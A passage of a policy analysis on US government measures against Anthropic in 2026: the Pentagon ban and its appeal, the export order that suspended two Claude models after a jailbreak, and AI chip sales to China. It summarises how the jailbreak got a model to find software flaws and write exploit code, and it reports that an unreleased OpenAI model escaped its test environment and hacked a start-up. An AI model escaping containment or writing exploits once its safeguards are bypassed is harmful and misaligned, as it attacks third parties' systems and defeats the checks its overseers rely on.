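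In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, upheld the designation. He held that Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". They did not dispute Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because they read that section as requiring a hostile motive.

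Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it appears next to words such as "sabotage". Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the majority's reading would cover an ordinary software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

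The majority has a point that a restriction trained into a model can interfere with a mission in a way that a contract clause cannot. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, until Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training is enough to make a supplier a risk, the law does not help distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones, and the secretary can choose which developers to exclude.

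The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin relied on Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy for AI safety. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's view that the contract mattered most, since he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. But his offer also makes the security case look weaker, because a company that would secretly sabotage a model would not become trustworthy by agreeing to a clause. The designation looks more like a way to pressure Anthropic in the negotiation than a defense against sabotage.

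On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse thought it would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

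As of the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors may use it in other work, and the ruling does not stop civilian agencies from using it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's August decision.

### What the ban did for security

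In these cases, the government cited the risk that an American supplier might tamper with its model in wartime, not the risk that China might pull ahead. It has shown no instance of Anthropic tampering with its model. Because of the ban, the Pentagon no longer has to wonder whether a planned operation falls within Anthropic's terms, but it could have achieved that by ending the contract.

The ban also deprived the Pentagon of a model that its secretary had praised. Contractors had to find where their products used Claude and, in some cases, rebuild them. The government's later behaviour suggests that it still wanted the company's technology. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model.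 The government gave her no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

Seventeen former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan and Avril Haines, cited competition with China in opposing the designation. They argued in an October court filing that it could deprive the government of access to advanced AI and discourage developers from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The administration can dismiss Sullivan and Haines as opponents because both held senior posts under President Biden. CCIA, the trade group that had wanted Congress to override state AI laws, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic and is harder to dismiss.

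*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute, in support of the Pentagon, pointed the court to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who has compared AI with nuclear weapons and should expect a government to want control of it. But if frontier models are inherently dangerous, OpenAI's are too, so the warnings support public control over every developer and give no reason to exclude Anthropic.

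### Who would check the military instead

If suppliers shouldn't set the limits, someone else has to, and the Pentagon already has some rules. A January 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases. In June 2026 the administration issued a national security memorandum on adopting frontier AI. It tells agencies what the president wants, and a president can change it without a vote in Congress. Department policy has the same weakness, since the officials it restrains can rewrite it.

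The department's inspector general can demand documents and interview staff, so the office is better placed than any supplier to find out how soldiers use a model. The risk scores that Claude records for each request would be an obvious place to start. But Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025. By law, the secretary can also stop an investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, although Congress must then be told.

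Courts have been more willing to review how the Pentagon buys AI than how it uses it. Anthropic could sue because it had contracts to lose, but people the military uses AI against would find it harder. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit refused to hear a claim by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory destroyed by American missiles in 1998, treating the decision to attack as a matter for elected officials. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the challengers could not show that the government was listening to them. Someone whose data a model has secretly analysed would face the same obstacle.

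Congress is therefore the most important check, and the only one that can settle what "lawful" means. It already requires yearly reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves. It could ban the bulk analysis of purchased data, as Amodei proposed in June. That would turn a clause in one company's contract into a rule for every agency and supplier. Supporters of the government should welcome such a law, because their main complaint is that a company was making rules that elected officials should make. The president's party controls both houses until January 2027, and Kriner's work on the Iraq war suggests that a majority seldom investigates a president of its own party. The Democratic majorities elected in November will have more reason to investigate.

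### Six systems in six countries

There is some evidence on how well democracies supervise AI that their own security forces use. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems:

- Flock Safety's number plate cameras in the United States
- live facial recognition vans in the United Kingdom
- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud
- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza
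- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang
- Sfera, which recognises faces in the Moscow metro

They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, using public sources such as audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism. At each stage they looked for features that enable six authoritarian practices, including weaker accountability and safeguards that exist only on paper. They had expected these features to differ considerably between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in different combinations.

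Sania and colleagues conclude that centralised systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. In their starkest example, the Israeli military said that analysts checked Lavender's suggested targets against international law, but investigative reports found that analysts spent only about 20 seconds on each one, confirming that the target was male, although the system misidentified around 10% of people. In Russia, the law on biometric data exempts intelligence, national security and police work altogether, so Sfera's operators face few legal limits. The exemption in the EU's AI Act is narrower and leaves police subject to the Act.

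The study offers little evidence about military systems in democracies, because Lavender is the only military system among the six. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public information in English, which favours those that journalists had already exposed. They did not look for features that protect against abuse, and they warn against generalising from six very different cases. The study can show that an elected government does not guarantee oversight of military AI, but not how often oversight fails. Systems in two countries can also share features without doing equal harm. Police in Xinjiang used their system to select Uyghurs for mass detention, whereas Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck, the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled, after audits found bias.

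Amsterdam could make that decision because outsiders had tested the system and officials had a measure of success to compare it with. The Pentagon could do something similar if Congress gave cleared evaluators access to test results before the armed forces adopted a model.

Sania and colleagues found that rules which depend on users' compliance are easy to ignore, and Anthropic's contractual limits were rules of that sort. They recommend that developers build safeguards into the system. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that follows this advice risks exclusion from defence work if the secretary objects to the safeguard. Congress could remove that risk by specifying which safeguards military models must have, because the Pentagon would then have little basis for treating a supplier as a saboteur for including them.

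## The June 2026 order to withdraw two AI models

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The department feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that night. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

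### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had enough hacking ability to qualify. Under one clause, the framework does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios reported in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful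 AI* (2026) that David Sacks had secured the voluntary approach.

Agencies were still designing the framework when Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards that block many hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

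Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the finding and acted within three days of the release.

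Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent his letter to Dario Amodei at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic would need a licence before any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

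Company staff and officials then met almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of Anthropic and of the approved organisations could use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

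Four days later, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, citing three promises from Anthropic. The company promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for joint research.

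### How a private letter can stop a model

American export law covers information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which technology needs an export licence, usually through public rules. It can also send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a licence for something it could previously do freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the bureau has fairly regularly used such letters to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not publish them.

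Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets him control emerging technologies essential to national security. The U.S. Code allows him to do this through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". The second power comes from a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia and certain other countries. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to inform a company "individually by specific notice".

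Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and be ready to defend the result in court. Congress exempted export controls from nearly all of these duties in the 2018 Act (text on FindLaw). An earlier export law had the same exemption, and ACUS, a federal body that studies government procedure, described licensing decisions under it as "final and unreviewable". A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it is much less likely to get a judge to consider whether the evidence justified the order.

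There is a sensible reason for the exemption, since Chinese buyers would stock up if the government had to announce a control on chips months ahead. Congress also kept a check by requiring the department to report to eight committees at least every 180 days on how it has used its emerging-technology powers. That reporting is far too slow to help a company whose product is off the market.

The order applied to Anthropic's staff because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign person on American soil has legally exported it to the country that person comes from. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so giving the technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco counts as exporting it to Canada. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out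 that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's foreign staff waited two weeks for their exemption.

### Whether the law allowed it

The law applies more clearly to those employees than to ordinary users. An engineer may handle the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which would let someone else run it. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. The House probably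 would not have passed the bill if the bureau clearly had that power already.

The government could reply that distillation makes a model's answers almost as valuable as its weights, a danger Anthropic has stressed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak under the existing rules. Those rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation may well be a good reason to change the rules, but the department had not changed them.

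The order's reach is also hard to reconcile with the regulation on military intelligence, which names particular countries. Lutnick could argue that a ban limited to China could be evaded, since a Chinese agent can open an account in Britain. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis.

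The emerging-technology power also applies only to technology that several departments have identified together, through a process that includes public comment. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Their letter of 18 June, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), contained twelve questions, including what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the letter imposing the order had needed no review by other departments, as S&P Global (2026) reported. That may be true, but the Act requires the departments to identify the technology before anyone sends such a letter.

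No court has settled these questions, so the department can use the same theory again. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Was there a real danger?

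The administration said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems.

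This fear was reasonable on its face. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and it differs from the version offered to the public only in its safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

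Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, also found them. Every model tested could also write the exploit for one of the flaws.

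If those tests are right, Chinese intelligence could still get everything in Amazon's report from a Chinese model, despite the order. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, ahead of a stock market listing, and they covered only the flaws that Amazon had found. The same technique might have worked on harder targets. Checking this would justify keeping Fable 5 offline for several days, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it offline for 18 days, unless the checks turned up something the government has not described.

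Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's assessment of the risk, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts may be compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but outsiders would need to see the assessment to know.

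The order brought some security benefits. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company could have done this while the model was still running, although the shutdown must have sped up the work. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

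### Control without a standard

The order shows that a government can stop a frontier model within hours, even one that its developer says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This power is valuable because developers will make mistakes that no test before release can catch. According to Anthropic, government, British and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon still found a way round one. But the power works only on models that stay on a company's servers, because a government cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

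Only days earlier, Amodei had asked for a power to block unsafe models as part of his plan for aviation-style testing. Anthropic objected to the lack of a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to justify withdrawing a model, developers could release almost nothing, since every safeguard in use has some weakness. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the government named no threshold that would refute it. Rozenshtein, who once advised the Justice Department on national security law, thought the legal framework was at least plausible but called the letter "standardless".

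Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill it takes to use
- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first criterion. The companies writing the standard would have to obey it, so a regulator should check their choices. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish its own control, with technical limits that apply to every developer.

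Without a published standard, nobody can tell whether the government treated Anthropic fairly. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Pete Hegseth said the order proved he had been right to throw the company out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. But on the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request, which counts against the idea that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic. However, the government made that request before GPT-5.6 was released, whereas it ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models after release and threatened prosecution.

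Companies that need a minister's approval also have a reason to stop complaining. On 12 June, Anthropic said the order violated basic principles of fair regulation. Less than two weeks later, it was "grateful to the administration", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Anthropic may simply have been pleased with the talks. But if developers keep quiet to protect their market access, voters lose one of their best sources of information about how officials use this power.

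The voluntary framework also looks less voluntary now that Kessler has told Congress that developers know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. Developers may therefore feel bound by a testing scheme that Congress never voted on. Kessler also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He is right that a rule can be useless, but in this case the lack of rules left the government to choose between doing nothing and shutting out every foreigner.

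Export law is a poor tool for the purpose because it concerns foreigners. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. Export law also doesn't deal with a model that causes harm by itself. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July and hacked a start-up. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded with a bill that would let the government's civilian cybersecurity agency order developers to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. An opinion article in CyberScoop expresses doubt that such switches will be a simple fix.

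### The view from abroad

Lutnick's order applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence officer. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, found this absurd from a government willing to sell advanced chips to China. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. Their reaction is a problem for Amodei's coalition of democracies, which needs allies to be willing to depend on American models. A country that uses Mythos 5 to defend its power grid now has to plan for losing access at short notice.

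In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University in Shanghai interpret Amodei's June essay as an attempt to impress investors, raise costs for competitors and repair relations with the Trump administration. They argue that a company that ties itself to state power may suffer when that power expands. Anthropic had urged Washington to treat AI as a strategic asset, and it lost its foreign customers when Washington did so.

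Yao and Guo are less convincing about Amodei's motives. They say his testing rules would burden start-ups and university laboratories, but Anthropic's framework exempts companies below its financial thresholds. His essay also probably wasn't meant to please the administration, because it asked for limits on government surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the administration had just punished Anthropic for insisting on both. As researchers at a Chinese public university, Yao and Guo have their own reasons to present American talk of safety as self-interest. But their warning doesn't depend on Amodei's sincerity, since Anthropic would have had to obey the letter whatever his motives were.

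### What a statute would have changed

Congress could let the government keep its power to act within hours and add most of the missing protections. The comparison below assumes that a law like the FRONTIER Act (introduced in July), with some additions, had been in force when the order was issued.

| Feature | Likely effect in June 2026 | Delay to a shutdown if the danger had been real |
|---|---|---|
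| Published standard of danger | A narrow jailbreak might not have met it | None, if the standard is workable |
| Written evidence for the developer | Anthropic could have tested the claim that night | Hours at most |
| Same test for comparable models | GPT-5.5 would have faced the same question | None, if the tests follow the order |
| Hearing soon after the shutdown | Fable 5 might have returned within days | None |
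| Hearing before the shutdown | Fable 5 might never have gone offline | Days or weeks |
| Expiry after 45 days | None, since the order lasted 18 | None |

Only a hearing before the shutdown would have caused a long delay, and that delay could have done serious harm. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of Mythos 5's capabilities, attackers could have used them against banks and hospitals during a week-long hearing. A law should therefore let officials act first and require them to justify the decision soon afterwards. Congress has written such rules before. One statute on GovInfo lets an agency head skip a required review in an emergency, but only for 14 days. Applied to Lutnick's order, that period would have ended on 26 June.

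Choosing the standard for a suspension is harder. The FRONTIER Act would allow one only for an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who has just heard about a jailbreak may not know whether it is that serious. If the law demanded full proof on the first evening, a dangerous model could stay online while engineers ran tests. Congress could accept a reasonable suspicion for the first few days and require stronger evidence to keep the model offline after that. A judge with a security clearance could examine whatever the government cannot publish, and the developer would at least know what it had to fix.

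## Selling AI chips to China

By June 2026, when the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, it had licensed the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced AI chips to companies in China. Congress and the executive had swapped their usual roles. Members of both parties in Congress wanted tighter export controls, citing the Chinese military. The Trump administration, which had cited China as a reason to oppose state AI laws, wanted to remain free to allow sales.

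### What the controls do

Developers train a frontier model on tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and need more chips to run it for customers. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) reports that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2018. Better methods can make up for some missing chips, but Anthropic points out that researchers also need computing power to run the experiments that lead to those methods.

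Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export to China any chip as good as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. The Commerce Department normally refused licences for the best chips. Washington and its allies also restrict exports of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, so Chinese factories cannot easily make equivalent chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that China's leading chip manufacturer fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan.

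In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The figures come from Chris McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations analysis. He multiplied the power of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make. McGuire was a technology official on President Biden's National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, so he was defending a policy that his administration had expanded. But his assumptions favour Huawei, because the figures depend on it making two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice his central estimates. With the central estimates, the 2027 figure falls to 1%.

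Epoch AI reached a similar result using a different method. It estimated that Huawei could make 1.5 million chips in 2026, based on how much high-speed memory, the part in shortest supply, the company could obtain. Those chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022), or just under 4% of Nvidia's output, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s. At the top of Epoch's range, the figure is 6%.

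These percentages compare only two companies' production, so they leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and the foreign chips that Chinese developers have bought, smuggled or rented. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, though the American chips were better on average. Anthropic itself cites a study that puts the American advantage at about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its controls, well below the 25 to 1 that the Huawei comparison implies.

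CSIS argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough compute to sustain one leading developer, so total compute may be the wrong measure. A government that can direct chips to a favoured company could keep it near the frontier even if the rest of the country's industry had too few.

### Whether they help Huawei

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long called the export controls a failure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*, he argues that they push China to develop its own hardware, and he wants American technology to be a global standard like the dollar. Customers who build on Nvidia's chips also learn its software, which makes switching later expensive.

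In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, to keep rocket technology from China. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He fears the American chip industry will lose business in the same way, because overseas sales help pay for American research. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

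That growth is real and consistent with the forecasts. At the same pace, Huawei would ship about 1.1 million chips in the year, close to McGuire's central estimate. The satellite case also differs in that Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the best machines from anyone, because the Dutch and Japanese companies that make them face restrictions too. Epoch AI found that Huawei's leading chip in 2025 contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

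The claim that controls started China's drive for its own chips is weak as well, since Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before 2022. The controls probably did give Chinese buyers a stronger reason to settle for Huawei's chips. McGuire thinks Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. If so, selling American chips to China would mostly add to its computing power rather than take orders from Huawei, as it might if Huawei had spare capacity. The evidence suggests that controls slow China this decade but may help its chip industry in the next.

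### The H200 decision

The administration's policies on AI and China came into conflict during one week in early December 2025. On the 7th, congressional negotiators published an annual defence bill that left out two proposals, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). One would have overridden state AI laws. The other, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support. On the 8th, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD a similar one, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, JD Supra reports. On the 11th, he signed the order against state AI laws.

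The rule that carried out the sale followed in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, on several conditions:

- shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers
- the exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones
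- the buyer must screen its own customers, to keep out unauthorised remote users
- an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave

The first two conditions protect American supply. The laboratory confirms that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims, but it cannot determine how the buyer will use the chip. The fee does not improve security either, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. The rule took effect on the day it was published, without public consultation.

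Kessler, the bureau's head, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). The administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). But they were still ahead of China's best chips. McGuire calculated that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the best chip China could previously buy, and reported that Huawei did not plan to match it until late 2027. Three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028.

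Between December and May, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips, and the department approved 879,868, about a quarter. If the approved chips were all H200s or AMD's equivalent, they would have roughly matched Huawei's entire output for 2026, by Epoch's estimate.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The US government approved these sales even though all four buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have Chinese military backing. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times investigation that found other approved firms had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. These links do not prove that the armed forces would have used the chips, and Tencent and Alibaba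 have vast civilian businesses.

None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. Nvidia says the licences came with strict conditions and that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The delay was most likely because Beijing did not want the chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that by mid-January David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. McGuire had interpreted China's earlier refusal of a weaker chip as a bargaining tactic to get better ones.

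Both explanations are awkward for the administration. If Beijing is turning chips away to protect Huawei, it does not intend to depend on American technology. If it is holding out for better chips, it expects them to help it catch up. The claim that sales fund American research is sound in principle, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. But Nvidia tells investors to expect nothing from China, so its research plans can hardly depend on sales there.

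Opposing state AI laws and approving the H200 sales are consistent if winning means selling the most American technology, since state laws might slow American companies and export controls reduce their sales. But a contest for market share is not enough to support the security-first argument. On security grounds, the administration had its priorities backwards, because it fought disclosure laws that probably set developers back by days and licensed enough chips to match a year of Huawei's production.

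### Rented chips and Megaspeed

Chinese developers could also rent American computing power abroad. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their flagship models on restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. This was legal because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A columnist in the Hindustan Times argues that the gap was deliberate, since renting kept Chinese developers away from Huawei and might have let Washington see their data. Renting out the chips is better than selling them, because the owner can cut off a customer's access. But the customer can still train models on them, and keeps the finished models after losing access.

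On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close the gap with a rule that requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. A data centre may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

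The rule came during a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to him. The two are not reported to be related. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Jensen Huang admitted an affair but says he does not believe she was a spy, and Beijing calls the allegation a smear. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed its directors.

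The government's response to Megaspeed matters more for security than the affair itself. Commerce agents had spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to the Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and referring a case to prosecutors can be a sign that officials take it seriously. But Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its export blacklist until 23 November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

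Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, although some attempts to inspect its shipments had been blocked (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). He had learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", but Nvidia did not put the company on its no-sale list until the summer of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly diverted a chip. The Justice Department is still investigating.

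Senators also asked about Huang's access to President Trump. Huang had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and lobbied for months before the H200 decision. Nobody has shown that the donation led to the policy, which Trump could have favoured on its merits. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

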